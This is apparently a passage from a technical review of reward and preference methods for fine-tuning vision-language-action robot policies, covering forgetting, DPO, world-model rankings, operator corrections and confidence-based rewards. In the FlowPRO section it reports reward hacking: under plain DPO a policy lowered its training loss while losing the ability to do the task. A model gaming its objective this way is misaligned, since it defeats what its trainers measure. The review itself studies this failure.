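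These policies had already learned much of what the new tasks require. Every LIBERO-Object task involves putting an object in a basket, so the five orange juice demonstrations mainly had to teach the policy which object to pick up. The researchers also chose one task per suite as representative, without explaining how. The wine bottle task is more informative than the orange juice task because SFT was still well short of perfect on it with the full data.

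### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

In the language-model studies that Liu and colleagues rely on, reinforcement learning damages old skills less than SFT, even when both learn the new task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in SimplerEnv and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. Reinforcement learning left old skills almost unchanged, while SFT improved on the new task at their expense. The reinforcement learning used only a success check as its reward, with no KL penalty.

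The next premise is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on inputs $x$ from the new task as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\pi$ the policy after it. To study the relation closely, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting there, and 71% in the language models.

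The last premise is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the initial policy. Training samples answers that are already likely under the policy and reinforces the successful ones. Suppose the image shows a 4 and the network already tends to answer "4". A reward for any even digit lets the network keep that answer, while SFT on the equally correct label "2" forces it to change.

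If this explanation is right, SFT with well-chosen labels should also cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels required the smallest change to the digit network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting evidently depended more on the solution the network learned than on the training algorithm.

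In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama on instruction following, so they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples. SFT gave much of the same benefit when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass over the data, but not when it generated them only once, before training.

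But Chen and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning's advantage can reverse in a simple model, where old knowledge and the new task are two separate bell curves. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old curve, slightly more than the 0.64 SFT lost. When the policy had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the second case. A robot policy that uses the same few movements for many tasks might be closer to the first.

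### Does the argument apply to action matching?

The biggest difficulty is that action matching removes the choice between solutions. A success check rewards every way of picking up the can, so the policy can keep whichever is closest to its old behaviour. LifeLong-RFT gives the highest reward only for reproducing the operator's chunk, which is also what SFT teaches. In the digit example, this would mean rewarding only "2", so reinforcement learning would have to change the network's answer, just as SFT does.

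The policy might still change less than under SFT in practice. It gets partial credit for near misses, and training can stop before it matches the operator exactly. SFT also keeps pushing the probability of the recorded tokens towards 1, while GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all eight chunks score the same. This could protect skills that the policy already performs reliably, but nobody has tested whether it does here.

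Training the policy only on the operator's observations weakens the argument further, because a small change in the policy there doesn't guarantee a small change on the observations it will reach when it acts. The OpenVLA experiment in *RL's Razor* doesn't test this case, because its policy trained on the observations it reached while acting in a simulator.

Replay also makes the setting different from that of the language-model studies, which measured forgetting on tasks outside the new training data. When the policy learns its seventh LIBERO task, 30 of the 40 demonstrations come from earlier tasks, and by the tenth task, 45 of 55 do. LifeLong-RFT and SFT may therefore differ mainly in how well they use a few old demonstrations.

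Liu and colleagues could check part of the argument without new robot attempts by measuring how far each method moved the policy's action probabilities on the new task's frames. If LifeLong-RFT forgot less without staying closer to the old policy, the explanation from *RL's Razor* would not account for the result.

### Which controls are missing

An SFT run with a KL penalty would test whether staying close to the old policy is enough to prevent forgetting, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. LifeLong-RFT's KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001. Chen and colleagues used 0.05, and even that made little difference in their experiments. So LifeLong-RFT's penalty probably isn't what protects the old skills, but a stronger one might help SFT considerably.

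Training effort also differs. With eight chunks per frame and 15 passes over the data, LifeLong-RFT scores up to 120 chunks for each frame. A fair comparison would give SFT the same computing time, or at least train it until it stopped improving. The paper doesn't report SFT's training time, learning rate or number of passes.

The learning rate could matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that SFT with a high rate learned the new task but forgot a lot, while a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but learned less. That trade-off alone wouldn't explain LifeLong-RFT's results, since it learned more and forgot less than SFT. But an SFT baseline with poorly chosen settings can do worse on both measures, and only SFT runs with a range of settings could rule that out.

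Another useful run would keep the policy's own samples but drop GRPO. For each frame, the policy would propose eight chunks, a program would pick the one closest to the operator's, and SFT would train on that chunk. If this worked as well as LifeLong-RFT, the gain would come from training on the policy's own proposals, and advantages and negative updates would be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues didn't report this run or repeat runs with different random seeds. Their ablation shows that the trajectory score is essential to LifeLong-RFT, but it only compares versions of the reward and doesn't compare reinforcement learning with a well-tuned SFT baseline.

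### Rewarding movements written in words

*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) applies action matching to a different kind of policy. During training, the policy's language model describes the next second of movement in words such as "move down 10 cm, close gripper". A separate flow-matching network, the action expert, produces the continuous movement from the language model's internal representation of the images, instruction and robot state. Because the action expert doesn't use the words, the policy doesn't have to generate any text while it controls the robot.

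After pre-training on human and robot recordings, Zha and colleagues trained the language model with GRPO and froze the action expert. The reward compares each written movement with the recorded one:

$$R=-\sum_b\left[\frac{\|p_b-p_b^*\|^2}{(2\text{ cm})^2}+\frac{\theta_b^2}{(10^\circ)^2}+\mathbb{1}[g_b\ne g_b^*]\right].$$

The sum covers the robot's two arms. For arm $b$, $p_b$ is the written change in position, $\theta_b$ is the rotation error and $g_b$ is the gripper command. Stars mark the recorded values. Suppose the recorded movement is "move down 10 cm, close gripper". Stopping 4 cm short gets a penalty of 4, while moving the full distance with the gripper open gets a penalty of only 1, though either mistake could make the robot fail to pick up the banana.

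The training needed no simulator success reports or rollouts. Each update used 32 recorded observations, with 64 written movements per observation. In later tests on simulated tasks, success rose for all three versions of the method. The reported gain was 19.4% when the policy wrote only movements during GRPO, and 12.7% when it also wrote out its reasoning first. Zha and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to reasoning about unfamiliar recordings, which worsened the movements that followed.

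Since the action expert was frozen, any improvement in the robot's movements had to come through the language model's changed representation. The higher success rates therefore show that training on words affected the continuous actions, but not how closely the two are linked. A better written description could in principle leave the movement unchanged or make it worse, because the expert was trained on the old representation. During training, the researchers tracked the score of the written movements and the error of the continuous ones on 224 held-out observations. They chose by hand a checkpoint that did reasonably well on both, but didn't report how much either measure improved.

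EgoLAP also leaves open whether reinforcement learning was necessary, because Zha and colleagues do not describe a run that continued SFT on the same held-out recordings. They call their reward an indirect form of imitation and recommend that future work use feedback on the task itself.

### Tests that resemble the training scenes

LIBERO usually tests a policy in the scenes from its demonstrations. Object positions vary a little, but the camera, lighting, background and wording of the instruction stay the same. A policy can therefore score well by recalling which movement belongs to a familiar scene, an ability that both SFT and action matching train.

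*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the benchmark's object layout, camera viewpoint, robot starting position, instructions, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes reduced some models' success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the camera viewpoint and starting position were among the most damaging. Changing the instruction had little effect, apparently because the models often ignored it.

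The 3.8-point gain on the original LIBERO is small compared with such a drop. It could disappear under a new camera angle, or grow if LifeLong-RFT preserves more of what the model learned in pre-training. Changing the arm's starting position would be an especially useful test, because it may put the arm where the recordings contain no action to match.

SimplerEnv offers a partial check, since policies trained on real images are tested there on simulated ones, and the gains are about the same size. But Liu and colleagues used only its visual-matching setting, which makes the simulated scenes look as much like the real ones as possible. They report no results on LIBERO-Plus, although both of their trained NORA-Long policies could be run on it without further training.

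## Ranking pairs of actions instead of scoring them

LifeLong-RFT gives every proposed chunk a numerical score, whereas preference training requires only a judgement of which of two chunks is better. This suits policies that produce continuous actions without tokens, and it lets a person or a general-purpose model judge the chunks. But if a program ranks the chunks by their distance from the operator's recorded movement, the policy still learns to copy that one movement.

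### How DPO learns from a pair

Researchers originally trained language models on human preferences in two stages. They trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people preferred, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise the predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaces both stages with a single loss, known as DPO.

They assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability of preferring chunk $a^w$ to chunk $a^l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

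$$P(a^w\succ a^l)=\sigma\big(r(a^w)-r(a^l)\big).$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, as in the obstacle example. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+C,$$

where $C$ is the same for every chunk at a given observation. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model:

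$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l)}\right)\right].$$

The reference policy is normally the policy after SFT. Suppose it gives 2% probability to a chunk that lowers the gripper onto the banana and 4% to one that drifts left. (Real chunks have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$. If training moves both probabilities to 3%, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.75. With $\beta=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $\log 2$, so $\sigma$ is 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41.

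Each update raises the log-probability of the better chunk and lowers that of the worse one. The update is weighted by the probability that the current policy implicitly assigns to the wrong order, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this weighting.

A ranked pair records which chunk is better but not by how much, so a difference of a millimetre can count as much as one of ten centimetres. GRPO has the same limitation with a group of two, because dividing by the standard deviation always turns two unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. With eight chunks, GRPO keeps some information about the gaps between their rewards.

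DPO can also reduce its training loss while making the better chunk less likely, which matters more for robots than this loss of detail. If both probabilities in the example fall, to 0.2% for the better chunk and 0.1% for the worse one, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.025. The training loss falls further, to 0.22, although the policy has become ten times less likely to lower the gripper onto the banana. The lost probability goes to chunks that nobody compared.

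### Flow-matching policies

The DPO loss requires the probability of each chunk. A token model provides it directly, but *CrossVLA* (2026) describes computing it for flow-matching policies as an open problem. This difficulty is why VLA-RFT needed an extra network for GRPO.

Preference methods commonly substitute the error that the flow-matching head minimises during SFT. For a chunk $a$, $\ell_\theta(a)$ is the squared error of the head's predicted direction, averaged over noise samples and noise levels. The head usually has a low error on chunks that it is likely to generate, so $-\ell_\theta(a)$ can stand in for $\log\pi_\theta(a)$. The loss becomes

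$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\ell_\theta(a^w)-\ell_\theta(a^l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(a^w)+\ell_{\text{ref}}(a^l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss and argues that preferences suit flow-matching policies because DPO doesn't need exact likelihoods. The original loss does contain them, but the method is practical because a rough substitute may be good enough to tell whether the policy has moved towards one stored chunk and away from another. The pairs can also stay fixed, so training doesn't have to generate new chunks for every update. *CrossVLA* reports that GRPO did worse than DPO within its computing budget, though only on one test suite.

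### Three ways to rank a chunk

NORA-1.5 adds a flow-matching head of about 400 million parameters to NORA-Long, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with LifeLong-RFT. After SFT on the target robot's demonstrations, the policy generates several five-step action chunks for a recorded observation. A program ranks the chunks without the robot executing any of them, then turns the ranking into pairs for DPO.

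The simplest ranking uses the total absolute difference from the operator's chunk $a^*$:

$$R_{\text{distance}}(a)=-\|a-a^*\|_1.$$

The alternative uses V-JEPA2-AC, a world model with 1.3 billion parameters. It takes the current image and the proposed chunk and predicts a list of numbers, $W(o,a)$, that describes the image after the chunk. The reward compares this prediction with the description $E(o_{\text{goal}})$ of a goal image from the demonstration:

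$$R_{\text{goal}}(a)=-\|E(o_{\text{goal}})-W(o,a)\|_1.$$

The goal can be either the last frame, which might show the banana on a plate, or a *subgoal*, the frame five steps ahead, which might show the gripper slightly lower. The combined reward is $R_{\text{goal}}+0.5\,R_{\text{distance}}$.

Suppose one action chunk is 0.4 from the operator's and its predicted image is 3.0 from the goal, while a second is 0.6 from the operator's and its predicted image is 2.8 from the goal. The first ranks higher on closeness to the operator's chunk, and the second ranks higher on the world model's prediction. Their combined rewards are −3.2 and −3.1, so the second ranks slightly higher overall. The factor of 0.5 doesn't make the world model twice as important in general, because the two distances have different units and can vary by different amounts.

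The world model is a learned judge, so only the distance ranking needs as little as LifeLong-RFT does.

Ranking also removes a protection that LifeLong-RFT's pose score offers. The scores $-d$ and $e^{-5d}$ always put two chunks in the same order, so the shape of the exponential no longer matters. In the earlier example, 40% of operators pass an obstacle on the left, 40% pass it on the right, and 20% lift the hand over it. A chunk that goes straight into the obstacle is closer than the left route to what everyone who didn't go left did, so it beats the left route in 60% of comparisons. For the same reason, it beats the right route in 60% and the route over the top in 80%. The exponential avoids this by giving very little credit to distant chunks, but in a ranking, the less distant of two bad matches still wins. This matters only if the policy sometimes proposes the straight chunk, and a policy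 that has already learned to go around may rarely do so.

### NORA-1.5 in simulation

Hung and colleagues compared the rankings on SimplerEnv, where the policy had to pick up a can, move one object near another, and open and close drawers. The table gives success rates in percent. The task columns and the first average are from the visual-matching setting, and the last column is from the benchmark's varied scenes.

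| Source of the ranking | Pick up can | Move near | Drawers | Average | Average, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 92.8 | 78.7 | 62.2 | 77.9 | 70.7 |
| Distance | 92.8 | 86.0 | 64.4 | 81.2 | 72.5 |
| Final goal | 93.6 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Subgoal | 95.5 | 81.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| Final goal and distance | 94.0 | 88.0 | 66.4 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| Subgoal and distance | 92.4 | 83.0 | 61.6 | 79.0 | 73.0 |

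In the matched scenes, distance alone gains 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the best combination, and most of its gain comes from the task of moving one object near another. This task also requires avoiding obstacles. Hung and colleagues suggest that a goal image leaves out this requirement, whereas the operator's movement satisfies it. This would explain why the final-goal ranking lowers success on the task by almost 5 points.

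They also consider ranking chunks by the final goal noisier than ranking them by the subgoal. A five-step chunk barely changes the banana's distance from the plate, so a small error in the world model's prediction could easily reverse the ranking of two chunks.

In the varied scenes, all five rankings fall within 1.1 points of one another, and the combination that did best in the matched scenes does worst. The results are averages of only two runs. They suggest that preference training has some benefit, but they don't reliably show which rankings work better than others.

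The differences are even smaller on LIBERO, where SFT already averages 94.5% and DPO reaches 94.9% with distance, 95.0% with the final goal and 94.8% with both. VLA-RFT's world model had a clearer advantage over action distance on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues trained it on LIBERO recordings, while Hung and colleagues acknowledge that limited adaptation data made V-JEPA2-AC's predictions noisy. A world model probably must predict the particular robot and scene well to rank chunks better than plain distance does.

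Hung and colleagues list an average of 87.9% on LIBERO for NORA-Long, while Liu and colleagues' SFT baseline for the same model reaches 91.8%. The training data or settings may differ, but that 3.9-point gap is as large as LifeLong-RFT's gain over SFT.

### NORA-1.5 on a real arm

The real-robot test used a Galaxea A1 arm, which was absent from NORA-1.5's pretraining data. Hung and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations of nine pick-and-place tasks. They then ran 13 test tasks ten times each. Many of these tasks used objects or instructions that weren't in the demonstrations.

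For this test they trained and ran the model's token output instead of its flow-matching head. The flow-matching head performed worse with only 50,000 frames from the new arm, compared with 4 million for SimplerEnv. The results below are therefore evidence about the rankings, but not about how well DPO works with flow matching.

| Task | Distractors | SFT | Distance | Final goal and distance | Subgoal and distance |
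|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango onto plate | Apple, grape | 7/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Mango onto plate | Apple, grape, orange | 1/10 | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Orange onto plate | Apple, grape, mango | 1/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Another added task | Not specified | 1/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Other nine tasks | None or one | 64/90 | 67/90 | 67/90 | 72/90 |
| All 13 tasks | | 74/130 | 75/130 | 80/130 | 91/130 |

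Overall, SFT succeeded in 56.9% of its 130 trials, distance alone in 57.7% (one more success), and distance with the subgoal in 70.0%. On the four tasks the researchers added to make the test harder, SFT had 10 successes, distance alone had 8, and distance with the subgoal had 19.

Ten trials per task give very little information about performance on any single task. If two policies both have a true success rate of 50%, their results will differ by at least two successes in about half of ten-trial comparisons. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate between under 1% and about 45%, so a change from one success to none is almost no evidence of a real difference.

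The totals are more informative. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1 to 25 points with subgoal and distance, and about −11 to +13 with distance alone. Distance alone may have helped or hurt. The combination probably helped, though the lower end of its interval is close to zero and it was the best of three rankings.

Hung and colleagues attribute the weak result to the variety of valid movements. If several routes lead to the orange, ranking by distance pushes the policy towards the recorded one, which they think adds noise in unfamiliar scenes. They also point out that a distance reward gives no guidance once the robot has left the demonstrated path, so the policy may not learn to recover from its mistakes. They designed the combined reward with both problems in mind, using the goal image to allow different routes and the operator's action to correct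 for the world model's noise.

They slightly exaggerate in saying that distance did worse than SFT on most tasks that involved putting an unfamiliar object in a familiar place, including all the new ones. Of those seven tasks, distance did worse on three, equally well on three and better on one.

The explanation is also incomplete. The subgoal comes from the same recording as the reference action, five steps later, so it allows different movements within a chunk but still directs the hand along the operator's route. The subgoal may have helped because it measures where the chunk takes the hand instead of how closely the commands match. Testing the subgoal alone would show whether distance contributed anything, but the real-arm experiments include only distance and its combinations.

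### FlowPRO and corrections from an operator

The pairs in NORA-1.5 come from a formula or a world model. In FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues get them from an operator who watches the real robot and steps in when something goes wrong. If the gripper is about to close beside a pen, for example, the operator stops the robot and rewinds it to just before the mistake. A headset shows the earlier camera image so that the operator can put the objects back. The operator then guides the robot through the correct movement. This gives two movements from the same starting point, the policy's failed one and the operator's correction.

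The method, which Wu and colleagues call "reward-free", still needs rollouts, a person who recognises failures, and demonstrations of how to correct them. The number of corrections is modest, at 90 to 161 per task over three rounds, after 298 to 773 ordinary demonstrations.

The two movements soon separate, so later points on the failed path have no matching correction. Wu and colleagues create one by drawing a smooth curve from each of these points back to the corrected path. The curve becomes the preferred chunk, and the policy's actual movement becomes the rejected one. They don't simulate the curve, but each chunk lasts only a second, and they leave out starting points near the end of the failed path, where the robot may be about to hit something.

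### What FlowPRO repairs in DPO

Replacing probabilities with errors makes DPO's weakness worse. The error on the preferred chunk can't fall below zero, but the error on the rejected chunk can grow without limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the network's predictions for rejected chunks worse. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in an image generator and counters it with extra loss terms that preserve the model's basic ability to generate images.

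FlowPRO adapts a remedy from *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025). It defines the implicit reward of a chunk as

$$r_\theta(a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(a)-\ell_\theta(a)\big),$$

which is positive if the policy has improved on the reference policy for that chunk. The loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(a^w)-r_\theta(a^l)\big)-\frac12\sum_{a\in\{a^w,a^l\}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(a)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-r_\theta(a)\big)\Big].$$

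The part before the sum is DPO. The sum is a penalty that grows as a chunk's implicit reward moves away from zero in either direction.

Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.5 on both chunks, and $\beta$ is 3.5, as in FlowPRO. Training could lower the error on the preferred chunk to 0.2 and raise the error on the rejected one to 0.8. Or it could raise both errors, to 0.7 on the preferred chunk and 1.3 on the rejected one. The gap is 0.6 either way, so plain DPO gives both results a loss of 0.30.

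| Errors on preferred and rejected chunk | Implicit rewards | DPO part | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.525 and −0.525 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | −0.35 and −1.40 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.93 |

With the penalty, the policy that improved on the preferred chunk has the lower loss. The penalty also stops the gap from growing forever, because beyond some point the penalty rises faster than the DPO part falls. FlowPRO adds ordinary SFT on the preferred chunks because the penalty discourages drift but doesn't train the policy to make the correction.

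States from the operator's corrections and the original demonstrations have no rejected chunk, so FlowPRO uses the same chunk on both sides of the pair. The DPO part then has no effect on the policy, and only SFT and the penalty remain. One loss can therefore train on comparisons and demonstrations together, which helps preserve the policy's earlier skills.

Wu and colleagues tested each part on a task in which two arms put cosmetic containers into a holder. After one round of corrections, the success rates in percent were as follows.

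| Training loss | Object positions within the SFT range | Object positions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowPRO loss | 94 | 91 |
| Without the SFT term | 88 | 81 |
| SFT alone | 90 | 75 |
| DPO with SFT | 87 | 70 |
| DPO alone | 13 | 5 |

With plain DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred chunks fell to around −100 but stayed above that of the rejected chunks. The policy ranked the pairs correctly but had become much worse at producing the operator's movement. Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which fits because the policy lowered its loss without learning to do the task. Adding SFT to DPO prevented the collapse, but the combination still did slightly worse than SFT alone, so failed movements helped only with the penalty. The experiment covers a single task, but a fall from 90% to 13% is far too large to be chance.

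NORA-1.5 uses plain flow-matching DPO without this penalty and still improves slightly over SFT. Its rejected chunks come from the policy's own proposals and may be close to the preferred ones, whereas FlowPRO's are movements that were leading to failure. The training lengths and values of $\beta$ may also differ. The risk from DPO's weakness therefore depends on the data and settings, and the implicit reward of the preferred chunks is worth monitoring during training.

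### FlowPRO's results

The full test covered four two-armed tasks: packing the containers, capping a pen, plugging in a USB lamp, and packing a pencil case. Wu and colleagues trained two flow-matching VLA models, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, with three random seeds each and tested every trained policy in 100 attempts per task. After three rounds, FlowPRO succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts and beat the best alternative by 2 to 5 percentage points on every task with both models.

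Comparing FlowPRO with a version of DAgger, which trains on an operator's corrections by supervised fine-tuning, gives the best estimate of what the failed movements add. The DAgger version collected corrections the same way and mixed old and new data in the same proportions, but ignored the rejected chunks. FlowPRO's success rates were 4 to 9 points higher, and 6.8 points higher on average. FlowPRO also beat a method that compared whole movements instead of individual chunks, by at least 3 points on every test and no more than 7 on most.

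This is much stronger real-robot evidence than NORA-1.5's, because there are far more attempts and all of training was repeated. But it supports a method that observes the consequences of the policy's actions. FlowPRO ranks a chunk lower because an operator saw it leading to a mistake, whereas a distance ranking uses only the chunk's difference from the operator's.

### A vision-language model as the judge

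A person has to supervise every FlowPRO correction. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLARE, which instead uses Google's vision-language model Gemini to compare behaviors. PLARE takes two short segments from a collection of recordings, shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each, and asks which segment does the task better. The policy then learns directly from the answers.

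PLARE gives each segment $\xi$ a score based on the probability that the policy would have taken its recorded actions:

$$S(\xi)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{S(\xi^w)}}{e^{S(\xi^w)}+e^{\lambda S(\xi^l)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the worse segment. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss resembles the DPO loss without a reference policy.

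Unlike a distance ranking, PLARE doesn't assume that every recorded action is right. Only about half of the 2,500 episodes recorded for its MetaWorld tests succeeded, and the comparisons are meant to separate good behaviour from bad. If all the recordings were expert demonstrations, there would be less to learn from comparing them.

Luu and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each of four simulated tasks. The policies were small networks that received exact object positions from the simulator, so the results may not carry over to VLA models.

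| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 51.9% |
| Reward model trained on Gemini's preferences | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's loss with correct preferences | 78.3% |

Both Gemini-based methods used the same labels, so the 8.3-point difference suggests that the extra reward model hurt performance. Luu and colleagues argue that its errors add to Gemini's and then carry into the reinforcement learning. They also note that the competing method was designed for training with new rollouts and might need more tuning on fixed recordings. PLARE's figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best setting for each task.

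Even without a reward model, the judge's mistakes still affect training. Gemini chose the wrong segment in roughly 20% to 30% of comparisons, and correct preferences would have added another 8.3 points on average. The loss was greatest on the task of sweeping a puck into a hole, where success was 65.5% with Gemini's preferences and 84.0% with correct ones. Three frames may not show whether a gripper is properly aligned, and a wrong answer directly trains the policy to repeat the worse movement. Luu and colleagues got better results by discarding pairs that Gemini rated as equal. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels.

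PLARE was also tested on a real arm, with 100 recordings and 1,000 comparisons per task. It had the highest success rate at both picking up a banana and opening a drawer, but each method had only ten trials, so this result is no more reliable than NORA-1.5's results on individual tasks.

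## Using the policy's own confidence as the reward

PLARE relies on Gemini to decide which of two movements is better. T2VLA, the method by Chen and colleagues that runs the policy without success reports, uses the policy's own confidence instead of an outside judge. It takes the policy's most confident attempt as a reference and rewards other attempts for resembling it. This helps only if the most confident attempt is usually a good one.

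### From confidence to a reference attempt

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts to pick up a banana. It samples its actions, so the attempts differ. For a policy that outputs tokens, the confidence of an attempt with $T$ steps is the average log-probability of its actions:

$$c=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a_1\mid o_1,\ell)+\dots+\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid o_T,\ell)}{T}.$$

If every action has a probability of 80%, the confidence is $\log 0.8=-0.22$. At 50%, it is −0.69. Every extra step adds a negative number to the sum, so without the division by $T$, short attempts would usually score higher than long ones. For flow-matching policies, T2VLA uses the probability of one step in the process that turns noise into motion, averaged over the attempt's action chunks.

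The most confident of the eight attempts becomes the reference $\tau^*$ for that round. T2VLA also keeps a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of the five most confident references so far for each task. The reward for an attempt $\tau$ combines its similarity to the new reference with its similarity to the closest attempt in the pool:

$$R(\tau)=w\,\text{Sim}(\tau,\tau^*)+(1-w)\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\text{Sim}(\tau,p),\qquad w=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c^*-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}},0,1\right).$$

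Here $c^*$ is the new reference's confidence, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest confidences in the pool. If confidences in the pool range from −0.50 to −0.30 and the new reference's is −0.35, then $w$ is 0.75. An attempt with a similarity of 0.90 to the new reference and 0.94 to its closest match in the pool gets a reward of 0.91. T2VLA then subtracts a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 and updates the policy with GRPO.

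If the new reference isn't confident enough to enter the pool, $w$ is zero and the reference doesn't affect the reward. The pool therefore protects training from a single poor group. It protects less well if the policy gradually becomes more confident in a wrong movement, because its newer attempts then replace the older ones in the pool.

### Comparing attempts with dynamic time warping

Two attempts can follow the same path at different speeds. If one hand waits briefly before moving, a step-by-step comparison treats every later step as wrong. Dynamic time warping avoids this by letting one step in an attempt match several steps in the other. For sequences $a_1,\dots,a_M$ and $b_1,\dots,b_N$, it calculates

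$$D_{i,j}=\|a_i-b_j\|_2+\min\big(D_{i-1,j},\,D_{i,j-1},\,D_{i-1,j-1}\big),$$

starting from $D_{0,0}=0$, with all other entries outside the table set to infinity. Each $D_{i,j}$ is the lowest total distance at which the first $i$ steps of one attempt can match the first $j$ steps of the other. The similarity is

$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{1+D_{M,N}/\max(M,N)}.$$

T2VLA first rescales each dimension to between 0 and 1. Suppose one attempt has heights 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and another has 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second stays at 0.2 for an extra step and finishes slightly lower. The values of $D_{i,j}$ are as follows.

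| | $b_1=0.2$ | $b_2=0.2$ | $b_3=0.6$ | $b_4=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1=0.2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| $a_2=0.6$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $a_3=1.0$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last entry is the difference between 1.0 and 0.9, plus the smallest of its three neighbours (0.3, 0.4 and 0), so the total distance is 0.1 and the similarity is $1/(1+0.1/4)=0.976$. The best alignment matches $a_1$ with both $b_1$ and $b_2$, so waiting adds no distance. A step-by-step comparison would give a distance of 0.8 over the first three steps and leave the fourth unmatched.

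This flexibility works well for positions but could cause errors with commands that move the hand by a set amount. Three commands that each move the hand down one centimetre can all match a single such command, so the comparison finds no difference even though one hand ends up two centimetres lower. Chen and colleagues describe the sequences as hand poses, but they draw the paths by adding up changes in position, so T2VLA may compare commands of this kind.

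### Gains in simulation

T2VLA improved several kinds of policy. Success rates are in percent.

| Policy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO, average of four suites | 91.0 | 97.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | LIBERO, average of four suites | 57.7 | 81.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | LIBERO, average of four suites | 77.1 | 85.1 |
| GR00T | LIBERO-Object | 58.6 | 98.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | RoboTwin 2.0, average of five tasks | 37.8 | 59.1 |

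SimpleVLA-RL brought the same OpenVLA-OFT policy to 99.1% on LIBERO using the simulator's success check. T2VLA therefore achieved about three quarters of that gain without using the check as a reward. Its gains on RoboTwin ranged from 7.5 points for placing an empty cup to 39.9 for hitting with a hammer. Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on a physical robot.

Rewarding similarity to a reference worked better than rewarding confidence directly. When the researchers used $c$ itself as the reward on LIBERO-Long, success rose from 86.5% to about 90%, then fell to around 84% or 85%. The full method reached 95.3%. They point out that successful attempts can differ in confidence, so a direct confidence reward penalises some of them for no good reason. T2VLA can also penalise a successful attempt that takes a different route from the references, but it doesn't penalise hesitation along the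 same route.

### Does confidence track success?

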